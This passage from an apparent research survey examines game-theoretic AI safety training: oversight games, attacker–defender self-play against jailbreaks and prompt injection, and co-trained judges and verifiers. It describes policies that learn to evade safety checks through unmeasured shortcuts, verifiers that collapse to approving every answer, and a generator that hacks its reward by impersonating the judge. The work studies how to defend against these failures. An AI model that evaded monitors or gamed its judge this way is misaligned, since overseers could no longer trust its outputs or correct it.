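| Agent plays | −32 | −35 |
| Agent asks | −35 | −6 |

Asking and overseeing is an equilibrium, and so is playing and trusting. If the human trusts, asking lowers the payoff by 3 and has no other effect. Overseeing is equally useless if the agent plays. Asking is worthwhile only if the human oversees more than 3/32 of the time, about 9%, and overseeing is worthwhile only if the agent asks more often than that. Independent learners move to the safe equilibrium if both start above this threshold, and learn to play and trust if both start below it. The convergence theorem for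 potential games covers both outcomes.

### The gridworld and tool-use experiments

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a policy to cross a 10 × 12 grid and then placed lava in three parts of its route. The human's correction was deliberately crude, a random action that did not enter the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and the system still reached the goal. Both sides intervened about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end. When the two sides had different penalties, their intervention rates diverged, but violations still fell to zero.

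The second experiment used 144 scenarios about AI assistants with access to tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but does not say when the access should end. A language model converted each scenario into a decision process with 7 to 10 states, usually including two or three risky ones. Two adapters on the same 30-billion-parameter model then learned separately, one as the agent and one as the human.

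Over ten runs, the average reward on 30 held-out scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. In risky states, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe states, these rates were 3.9% and 2.7%, although the agent in one run asked 19.3% of the time.

Before training, both models already chose asking or overseeing in about 85% of risky states, far above the 9% threshold. Both had been prompted to do so when a task was ambiguous or an action could cause harm. In safe states they started at 40–50%, so a large part of what they learned was when not to ask or oversee. The experiment shows that two language models can coordinate through separate updates, but it does not test a real human or a start near the unsafe equilibrium.

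### Assumptions as design specifications

Overman and Bayati assume that the potential function aligns the incentives in advance and that oversight has no effect unless the agent asks for it. A sceptic could object that these assumptions remove the difficult part of the problem. Overman and Bayati reply that the conditions are specifications for the developer to meet by setting the costs and penalties. They rule out forced overrides on purpose, to model systems in which these are too costly or infeasible and to isolate the agent's incentive to defer.

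That answer is reasonable when a developer writes both rewards, as in the two experiments, but weaker when the overseer is a person, whose costs and preferences the developer cannot set. Overman and Bayati allow for some disagreement. If each side's private reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this bound is 400κ, so even a small disagreement leaves room for a large loss.

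The shared reward also requires a label for every unsafe action. A developer who could compute these labels during deployment could just block those actions, so the design is most useful when labels are available during training but not during deployment. Even then, meeting the specification determines the training reward but does not determine how the agent will behave in unfamiliar states.

### Relying on corrections and working around them

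A task policy may learn to depend on the safety policy or to get around it. The incentive to depend on it is strongest when the safety policy can override the task policy's actions. Suppose the safety policy detects every proposed shortcut and replaces it with compliant work. The task policy then gets a reward of 0 whether it complies or proposes the shortcut, so its reward doesn't discourage proposing shortcuts. The task policy may therefore be unsafe on its own, even though the combined system is safe.

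If the safety policy misses a fraction m of shortcuts, each proposal earns m on average, and training pushes the task policy to propose one every time. With m = 5%, 5% of episodes then contain a missed shortcut. Charging the task policy an amount f for each override makes shortcuts unprofitable if

f > m/(1 − m).

The required penalty is about 0.05 when m = 5%, 1 when m = 50% and 9 when m = 90%. DESTA's task reward has no such penalty. Adding one would reduce the task policy's dependence on the safety policy, but it would also increase the advantage of shortcuts that the safety policy fails to recognise. If the safety policy keeps training, it may learn to recognise them, and the two policies could then cycle as in the inspection game.

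A learned penalty makes dependence less likely, because the developer deploys the task policy without the multiplier. Its weakness is that the limit applies only to measured shortcuts, so if half of all shortcuts go unmeasured, a 25% limit permits a true rate of 50%. If the task policy can choose a kind of shortcut that the measurement always misses, it can take that shortcut in every episode while the multiplier falls to zero. The limit is also an average, so a policy can satisfy it by behaving perfectly on most tasks and badly on a few.

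In the Oversight Game, dependence is intended, and the frozen policy cannot adapt to the corrections. But the agent's habit of asking still depends on an attentive partner. In the 80% risk example, if a distracted human oversaw only 5% of risky steps, an agent that always asks would cause a violation in 76% of them. Further training would teach it to stop asking, because 5% is below the 9% threshold. The agent can work around the human simply by playing, and only the violation penalty discourages this. If the reward registered fewer than about 19% of violations, playing and trusting would earn both sides more than asking and overseeing.

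Developers can test how much the task policy depends on corrections by running it in a sandbox with the safety policy switched off. They can test how easily a policy can work around the safety policy by freezing it and training a new task policy against it. Both tests need a measure of harm that was not used in training, because a policy that has learned to lower the measured cost without reducing the harm would pass an evaluation based on the same cost.

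## Training attackers and defenders against each other in language models

Several research groups keep training an attacker alongside the defender, instead of testing a safety policy once by training a new policy to get around it.

### How the game works

A round usually starts from a seed prompt, which may be a harmful request or a benign one:

1. The attacker rewrites the seed into a new prompt.
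2. The defender answers the new prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
4. The training algorithm turns these labels into rewards and updates one or both models.

In MAGIC, the method that Wen and colleagues developed, the defender gets 1 for a harmless answer and −1 for a harmful one. It gains another 0.5 if it refuses when the seed is harmful or answers when the seed is benign, and loses 0.5 if it does the opposite. The defender's total is therefore:

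| | Refuses | Answers harmlessly | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful seed | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign seed | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker gets the negative of this total, plus or minus 0.5 depending on whether it follows the output format. Without benign seeds, the defender could get the highest reward by refusing everything.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rewards in a method called Self-RedTeam. Its grader also labels the rewritten prompt, and the attacker gets a reward for preserving the seed's intent. MAGIC takes the label from the seed and has no such reward, so an attacker whose harmful prompts are always refused can do better by turning the harmful seed into a harmless prompt that the defender answers. This would raise its reward from −1.5 to −0.5, not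 counting the format reward. MAGIC discourages this only through the attacker's instructions.

### What the safety theorems prove

Both methods come with a theorem about safety at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues consider a zero-sum game in which the defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe one and exactly 0 for a refusal, which is always available. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is short:

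1. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely.
2. An attacker that always sends this prompt holds the defender to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well.
3. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so its policy was not a best response.

Wen and colleagues object that if the defender randomises, this argument applies only to its average reward on each prompt. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt whose best answer is a refusal, which earns the defender 0. On another prompt, a helpful answer earns 1 and an unsafe answer earns −1, and the defender gives each half the time. The average reward there is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would answer the other prompt unsafely half the time.

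MAGIC's theorem excludes this case by using subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's answer to every prompt must earn the highest available reward. If a refusal always earns at least 0, the defender never gives an answer with a negative reward.

The guarantee depends on the reward weights. With the weights in the table, refusing always earns at least 0.5 and harmful answers always earn less than 0. If the refusal term were worth 2 instead of 0.5, refusing a benign request would earn −1 and answering it harmfully would earn 1. That harmful answer would then meet the theorem's definition of a safe answer, which is one that earns at least 0.

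Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The results suggest that it did not. After MAGIC training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of the adversarial test prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset, as judged by the same grader that supplied the training reward. At a subgame perfect equilibrium, this figure would be zero. Wen and colleagues nevertheless describe the game as reaching an equilibrium, because results between attackers and defenders from different stages of training levelled off.

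Training may converge better here than in the inspection game because the defender sees the prompt before it answers, so its best answer to a given prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use this to argue that their version of the game has a unique equilibrium if the models are tables with separate entries for every prompt and training penalises departures from the starting models. In principle, such a defender could learn its best answer to each prompt separately, and the attacker would then face a fixed opponent.

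A neural network does not have separate entries, so learning to resist one attack can weaken its resistance to another. If the reward depends on the seed, as in MAGIC, ambiguous prompts can also bring back the cycle from the inspection game. Refusing such a prompt earns the defender more reward than answering it harmlessly only if more than half of its seeds are harmful. While the defender answers, the attacker gains by turning harmful seeds into that prompt, and once the defender refuses, the attacker gains by doing the same with benign seeds.

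### One set of weights or two

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles at every step. Liu and colleagues chose this design because it needs no more memory than ordinary safety training and a model that attacks itself may expose its own blind spots. Without the optional supervised training described below, a run takes 44–48% longer than training only the defender.

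However, sharing weights weakens the link to their theorem. The proof lets the defender switch to refusing everything while the attacker stays the same, but a change to shared weights can affect both roles. The attacker refused to write an attack in 25% of sampled cases when the shared model was Llama 3.1, and in about 0.1% or fewer with the Qwen models. Paulus and colleagues also object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe to deploy as the defender.

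MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender because Wen and colleagues expect the opposed objectives to pull shared weights in conflicting directions. It alternates between them, training the defender for 15 steps and then the attacker for 15. Before this, the attacker learns from examples of rewritten prompts with written-out reasoning, since an ordinary chat model often refuses to act as an attacker.

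Three groups have tested Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, and the table gives the share that produced an unsafe answer. AdvGame is Paulus and colleagues' method.

| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | – | – |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | – |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | – | 8.5% |

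Separate weights are associated with lower attack success, but the methods also differ in their graders, rewards and training algorithms, so the table does not isolate the effect of sharing weights. All three methods took their training seeds from WildJailbreak, so it is a favourable test for them.

Measured safety depends heavily on the choice of grader. On 320 plainly harmful requests, MAGIC's training grader marked 25% of the original model's answers and 1.9% of the trained model's answers as unsafe. When GPT-4o graded answers to the same requests, the rates were 26% and 13%. The defender may have learned to give answers that its training grader accepts but GPT-4o marks as unsafe. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the two graders also produced different rates for the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (9% against 18%). Liu and colleagues checked for the same problem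 by training with one grader and testing with another, and most of their safety measures still improved.

### Rewards that are not exactly opposed

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker wins if its prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, even though nobody has learned anything about safety. In AdvGame, the attacker therefore has a specific goal for each kind of seed. It tries to get a helpful answer to a harmful request or make the defender deflect a benign one, so gibberish doesn't count as a success.

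AdvGame updates two separate models in every iteration. Its grader picks the better of two answers, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them individually. Copies of the two models, with weights that are moving averages of the originals' weights, generate the training examples, so the data changes more smoothly.

Paulus and colleagues removed these features one at a time. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the grader scored answers separately, to 49.5% without the moving averages, and to only 16.6% with a frozen attacker. In this experiment, stable training data and a better grading method mattered more than an attacker that keeps learning.

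The reason the moving averages help so much is not obvious. In the inspection game, if each agent followed its gradient against a moving average of the other's rate, the pair would spiral outward, because each would be responding to outdated behaviour. The averages may help by smoothing out noise. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without them the models overfit to recent changes.

AdvGame preserved Qwen's general abilities, with its score on a broad knowledge test staying at 71.8%. But the Llama defender answered 69.9% of benign prompts that looked harmful, down from 98.8%.

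### How much a learning attacker adds

The other two methods have similar ablations. This table again gives attack success on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Attacker keeps learning | Fixed attacker or fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 56.6% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 12.7% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 16.6% |

MAGIC's defender resisted attacks better when trained against a frozen attacker, but it also refused more ordinary requests. It answered 81% of the benign prompts in one test, compared with 94.5% when trained against a learning attacker. A model trained on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, answered only half of the benign prompts that resembled attacks. The learning attacker in MAGIC therefore mainly improved the balance between safety and helpfulness.

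Self-RedTeam has a modest advantage over fixed attacks for this model. The two versions performed about equally on two other collections of attacks, and self-play had 50% more training examples. The advantage on WildJailbreak was larger for the 14-billion-parameter model (37.2% against 50.5%). These figures are for versions that also include supervised training on ordinary conversations. Without that supervised training, the larger model's win rate in a test of instruction following fell from 37% to 21%.

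A learning defender has a clearer effect on the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of a sample of its attacks used the same tactic, compared with 30% for the most common tactic in self-play. An attacker that earns the most from one tactic has no reason to keep others unless the defender learns to resist that tactic.

### A partner that gives feedback

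In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the attacker with an adviser. In their method, WaltzRL, a conversation agent drafts an answer, and a feedback agent decides whether the draft is unsafe or refuses without good reason. If the draft has either problem, the feedback agent writes advice and the conversation agent revises the answer. Both models learn at every step of joint training, and the developer deploys them together, so an attack has to get past both.

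The conversation agent gets 1 for an answer that is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

αDL + λL + γF,

where D is the change in the conversation agent's reward after the revision, L is 1 if the feedback agent labelled the draft correctly, F is 1 if its output has the right format, and α, λ and γ are weights. The factor L in the first term is there because the labels became less accurate in training without it.

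As a side effect, this factor cancels the penalty for making a good draft worse. A draft is revised only if the feedback agent labels it bad, so advice can spoil a good draft only when that label is wrong. In that case L is 0, and the feedback agent loses at most the label reward.

WaltzRL reduced the rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%, and the rate of unnecessary refusals on another test from 45.3% to 9.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the advice with a standard sentence based on the correct labels worked less well, so the advice helps by more than conveying those labels. The conversation agent needed especially persuasive advice to answer benign requests that it had refused.

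The aligned goals in WaltzRL remove the incentive for one agent to undo the other's progress. They also remove the source of new attacks, because no model learns to write harder prompts. As the conversation agent improves, it produces fewer bad drafts for the feedback agent to learn from.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI published the largest experiment of this kind, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026). It trained an attacker with roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. *GPT-Red* focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. The defender should ignore the planted instructions and finish the task.

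In each round, the training system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker. The attacker can test attacks on the defender before submitting one. If automatic checks find that the attack changes anything a real attacker could not control, the attacker gets a reward of 0. The system then inserts the attack and lets the defender continue. The attacker's reward depends on whether the attack achieves its goal, and the defender's on whether it resists and completes the original task.

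Wallace and colleagues studied how the attacker and defender learned in smaller controlled runs. Attack success against a given defender repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones later. The defender's robustness on tests outside the training data rose almost steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than when the attacker was frozen, even if the frozen attacker could try out its attacks first.

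In tests against defenders from other stages of training, later attackers were better at breaking all the defenders, with few exceptions. Attackers trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender.

Even in self-play, attackers that faced a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders, especially ones that were robust to different attacks, prevented this. In one demonstration, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and attacks that succeeded against one defender often failed against the others. Being able to try out attacks is probably important because it helps the attacker identify which defender it faces and choose an attack to match. If it couldn't tell the defenders apart, it would do best with whichever attack works most often on average.

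It is unclear how much of the main run was strictly self-play. Wallace and colleagues write in their abstract that the defenders trained simultaneously, but in describing the main run they mention a set of past models up to GPT-5.5. If those models were frozen, GPT-Red was solving an ordinary single-agent problem against a mixture of fixed opponents. Attacker and defenders would then have adapted to each other across model generations, because OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.2.

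### Progress, cycling or both

When attack success dips and then recovers, the two agents may be making progress or cycling. They are making progress if the defender still resists old tactics and the attacker has to find new ones, and cycling if the defender has forgotten how to resist old tactics and the attacker can go back to them. A cross-play table can show which is happening.

In the tests by Wallace and colleagues, early attackers performed poorly, and later ones kept their advantage against old defenders. Together with the rising robustness on outside tests, this is good evidence that the controlled runs made progress rather than merely cycling.

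The dips still show that each side was adapting to the other's current habits, so training probably combined local back-and-forth with general improvement. The comparison of attackers covers only one type of task, and individual tactics may have disappeared and returned without changing the overall trend. Early progress also does not rule out cycling later, when easy improvements have run out. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go also looked like steady progress until researchers trained a new opponent.

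### Defenders against unfamiliar attackers

An attacker from the same training run is a poor test of the final defender. Wen and colleagues compared MAGIC's attacker with an untrained one on 600 harmful requests. The trained attacker succeeded more often against the original Qwen model (58% against 37%) and against three other models. Against the defender it had trained with, which had learned to resist it in particular, it succeeded only 9% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained attacker (10.5%).

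Paulus and colleagues gave the finished Qwen defender a harder test by attacking it with three existing automated methods, which search for prompts that work on a given model. The two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7% and 10% of the time, down from 45% and 49% against the original model. The third, which uses the model's internal gradients and produces unreadable text, succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. AdvGame's training penalises unreadable prompts, so the defender trained against few of them.

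Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. In one set of scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time. They also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. In that test and other held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks.

These tests vary the scenarios and the strength of the attacks, but they use an attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had already encountered. A stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which assumes that weaknesses remain.

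## Training a model together with its judge or verifier

Attackers and defenders keep adapting because each gains from the other's mistakes. A model trained alongside its own judge or verifier can have the opposite problem, where the two converge on agreeing with each other regardless of whether the model's work is correct.

### How agreement can become useless

Suppose a generator answers questions and labels each of its answers right or wrong. A verifier reads the answer and adds its own label. There is no answer key, so the developer gives both agents a reward of 1 if the labels match and 0 if they differ.

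Consider only the wrong answers. If the generator labels them right with probability g and the verifier does so with probability v, each agent's expected payoff is

gv + (1 − g)(1 − v).

The slope is 2v − 1 in g and 2g − 1 in v. With very small gradient steps, g + v − 1 changes at the rate 2(g + v − 1), so it moves further from zero in whichever direction it started. Both agents end up approving every wrong answer if g + v starts above 1, and rejecting every one if it starts below 1. If they start at g = 0.7 and v = 0.4, for example, the verifier catches most errors at first, but both agents still end up approving them all.

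Right answers form a separate game with the same payoffs. Together, the two games have four stable outcomes, and each outcome pays both agents 1:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Rejected | Accurate labels |
| Approved | Approved | Everything approved |
| Rejected | Rejected | Everything rejected |
| Rejected | Approved | Reversed labels |

The shared reward prevents cycling but does not favor accurate labels over the other outcomes. If the judge always gives the same verdict, a generator trained to earn approval gets no signal about which answers are better.

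Using true labels for part of the verifier's reward can prevent universal approval. Let s be the share of wrong answers on which the verifier is rewarded for matching the true label instead of the generator's. Starting from g = 0.7 and v = 0.4, learning still ends in universal approval at s = 10%, but at s = 20% both agents learn to reject wrong answers. Pairs that start close to universal approval still converge to it unless s exceeds 50%, because the verifier's slope against a generator that always says "right" is 1 − 2s.

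### When a model marks its own work

When a model and its judge share weights, the judge is more likely to end up approving every answer. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on instructions with several requirements. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist. Command R7B answered the prompt and judged its own answer against every item, and its reward rose with the number of items it marked as met. Over 400 steps, its score on IFEval, which checks instruction following with fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

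Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" and give two reasons for it. A model is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it tends to produce. An update to shared weights can raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient, without improving the answers.

To stabilise training, they also trained the model to judge labelled examples and its own recent answers, using only those answers on which its repeated votes were clear. They penalised "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist overall. With eight votes per item, the IFEval score rose to 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show that the remedy would keep working for 400.

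Rewards can also inflate while accuracy stays the same. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Training with the same algorithm but rewarding exact matches with the answer key raised accuracy by about 3 points and did not inflate the verdicts.

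### When the verifier rejects everything

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite collapse, in which the verifier came to reject almost every solution, right or wrong. They trained models on maths problems without an answer key, treating a model's most common answer to each problem as correct. In their baseline, where the collapse occurred, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved a problem, checked its solution and tried again if the check failed. Final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and the accuracy of first attempts then collapsed too.

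Pan and colleagues blame the training data. Solutions that reach the most common answer tend to resemble each other, while other solutions vary widely, so the verifier overfitted to the features of rejected solutions. Their method, CoVerRL, balances the data. For each problem, the verifier checks up to eight solutions that reach the most common answer, which it should approve. It makes the same number of checks on a solution with the rarest answer, which it should reject.

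When half the examples call for acceptance and half for rejection, a verifier that always gives the same verdict is right half the time. If 80% of the examples called for rejection, it could be right 80% of the time by always rejecting.

The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each output by how far its reward is above or below its group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If the verifier approves with probability p, the group's update to the log-odds of approval is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). For a verifier that approves 90% of the common answers and 50% of the rare ones, the updates are proportional to 0.3 and 0.5, so training concentrates on the rare answers, where the verifier is weaker. Both updates are zero if the verdict never varies. Balanced sampling can therefore help prevent a collapse, but it is unlikely to reverse a complete one.

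The experiment does not isolate the effect of balanced sampling, because the baseline used a different algorithm, PPO.

CoVerRL also drops a problem from training if the verifier rejects most of the solutions with the most common answer. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the share of wrong answers the verifier caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the verifier discarded about 5% of right ones. Llama's final accuracy averaged 35.3% across four tests, compared with 29.4% when it was trained on majority votes without a verifier.

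### Why the data filter mattered

Some systems also generate their own training tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to propose short Python programs and to predict their output. The proposer earned more reward when the solver failed. The solver earned reward either for predicting the real output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. A filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

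Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one integer value. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| How the proposer's tasks were scored | Solver's reward | Filter | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | Yes | 71% | 61% |
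| Real output | Agreement | Yes | 67% | 63% |
| Proposer's claimed output | Agreement | Yes | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | No | 0.2% | 50% |
| Proposer's claimed output | Real output | No | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | No | 0.2% | 38% |
| Proposer's claimed output | Agreement | No | 0.7% | 18% |

All four Python runs without the filter collapsed, but not all for the same reason. Within about 200 steps, solvers with the agreement reward learned to give the same answer on almost every attempt, and their answers were almost never right.

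When the solver's reward depended on the real output, the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on random hashing, number formatting or side effects. The solver fails on these programs, so the proposer earns a high reward for them. If a task has no stable right answer, the solver learns nothing useful from it, even when the reward is based on the real output.

The artificial language rules out such tasks, and solvers trained there with the real-output reward stayed near their starting accuracy. So whether removing the filter causes collapse under every reward depends on the environment. The filter also executes the programs, so even the training runs with agreement rewards used some information from outside the model.

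When the proposer was scored against real outputs, a solver trained without filtering to make its own attempts agree collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that clean, well-structured programs make agreement easier, but this does not fit well with their argument that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs.

A filter that lets some failed programs through can do damage that is hard to notice. Pu and colleagues varied the share let through while both roles trained without real outputs. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was 65.1% at 20% and 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, an average over a wider set of tests remained slightly above its starting level.

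### Two models that supervise each other

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) has two separate language models supervise each other. Each answers an unlabelled problem 12 times and earns reward for matching the other's most common answer.

Their theory gives the same threshold as the labelling game. Let p_A and p_B be the two models' probabilities of answering a problem correctly, and treat all wrong answers as a single answer. If both models learn at the same rate, they converge to the right answer when p_A + p_B > 1 and to the wrong one when the sum is below 1. A model that rewards itself converges to the right answer only if its probability is above 1/2. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, self-rewarding leaves the weaker model wrong, while mutual supervision corrects it.

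Yang and colleagues stress that this enlarges the set of starting points from which both models become right. It also enlarges, by the same amount, the set from which both become wrong. From starting points of 0.7 and 0.2, the stronger model would have learned the right answer alone but now learns the wrong one. Mutual supervision therefore helps when the models' majority answers differ, if the model with the right answer is usually more confident.

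Mutual supervision helped in the experiments. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.4% over seven tests before training, 54.9% after training on its own majority votes, and 58.3% after training with a Llama model, where one of the two models saw rephrased problems. The self-rewarding run collapsed late in training and ended about 22 points lower on a maths test.

Gains seem to depend on how much the two models differ. At the end of training, pairs from the same model family agreed on about 80% of problems, compared with 68% for pairs from different families. Across 12 runs, lower agreement was associated with larger gains over self-rewarding.

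### Debate and its equilibrium assumption

In debate, two models argue about an answer before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model. The arguments are meant to let the judge evaluate work that would otherwise be too difficult. In a recursive debate, one model splits its argument into smaller claims and the other chooses which to challenge.

A dishonest model can exploit this by hiding an error where neither side can find it. For example, it could claim that a huge number has no factors and split this into claims about separate ranges. A quick test may show that a factor exists, but finding the range that contains it may be infeasible.

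Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job:

1. A prover splits its claim into q subclaims.
2. An estimator assigns probabilities to their answers.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a human can check the claim directly.

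In each round, the prover earns reward if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its old one in the direction the prover predicted. A prover that cannot find its own hidden error cannot reliably predict that direction.

The guarantee for honest provers requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a claim depends on what most studies found and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. For a proof that fails if any of its q steps fails, ρ is q.

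With d levels of splitting, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average when its argument is stable. For any prover, some estimator limits the average payoff to about that amount times the prover's accuracy. If stable and answerable arguments are almost always available, the prover therefore answers almost every question correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which it commits first.

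Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that training reaches this equilibrium but do not prove that any method does. Their proof constructs the estimator by gradient descent using the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of its definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

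### Debate training against a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) studied a simpler debate in maths, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A generator solved a problem, and a critic wrote a short argument against the solution. A weaker, frozen model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes for its answer, and the critic's was the remaining share. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles, and the true answers were used only for evaluation.

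Without a critic, the generator learned to hack the reward by winning votes without solving the problems. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on held-out problems fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

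Some of the delay in hacking may reflect slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times smaller, and only half of each batch trained the generator.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its arguments grew longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Frozen critics did no better than no critic, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning.

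Kenton and colleagues found no clear cycling in a cross-play table of generators and critics. However, they only compared checkpoints that were at most 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle. The generator and critic also learned at the same time with shared weights, unlike the leader and follower in the prover-estimator theorem.

Debate's success also depends on how well the judge uses the arguments. Two 2026 studies examined this without training the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate improved a weak judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues)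 found that debates on unfamiliar scientific topics raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges had no comparable gain in most settings.

### Frozen and learning judges

A frozen judge gives the policy a fixed target, so the two cannot cycle through adaptations to each other or settle into a useless agreement. But the judge's weaknesses also stay fixed, and the policy can learn to exploit them. How much the policy learns depends heavily on the judge's quality, as these IFEval scores from *Soft-SVeRL* show. Command R7B scored 73.9% before training.

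| Verifier | Training steps | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B itself, learning without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Command R7B itself, learning with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Initial version of Command R7B, frozen | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, frozen | 200 | 84.0% |
| Fixed rules | 200 | 87.2% |

The frozen copy neither helped nor hurt. A stronger frozen model worked much better than self-verification with safeguards, although the runs differed in length.

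A frozen judge can also become outdated. When Pan and colleagues froze the verifier in CoVerRL, Qwen3-1.7B's final accuracy on a maths test was 64.6% instead of 71.9%. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that freezing a critic that advises an agent lowered final performance in every environment tested. On a simulated shopping site, training with the frozen critic went well early on but fell behind later, probably because the critic's advice no longer fitted the agent's subtler mistakes.

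Judges that keep learning do not always collapse. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge learned alongside one model that wrote tasks and another that solved them, and its accuracy on a separate judging test rose from 92.6% to almost 94%. The separate test is essential because a policy and its judge can agree just as much after a collapse.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) combines the two approaches by freezing the judge and training the scoring rubric. Training switches from the policy to the rubric when the scores no longer separate better answers from worse ones. The average policy phase shortened from 27 steps in the first half of training to about 21 in the second, which suggests that each rubric stopped separating answers sooner as the policy improved. This method outperformed switching on a fixed schedule and needed fewer updates. But the same judge applies every rubric,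 so the policy could still learn to exploit errors the judge makes under all of them.
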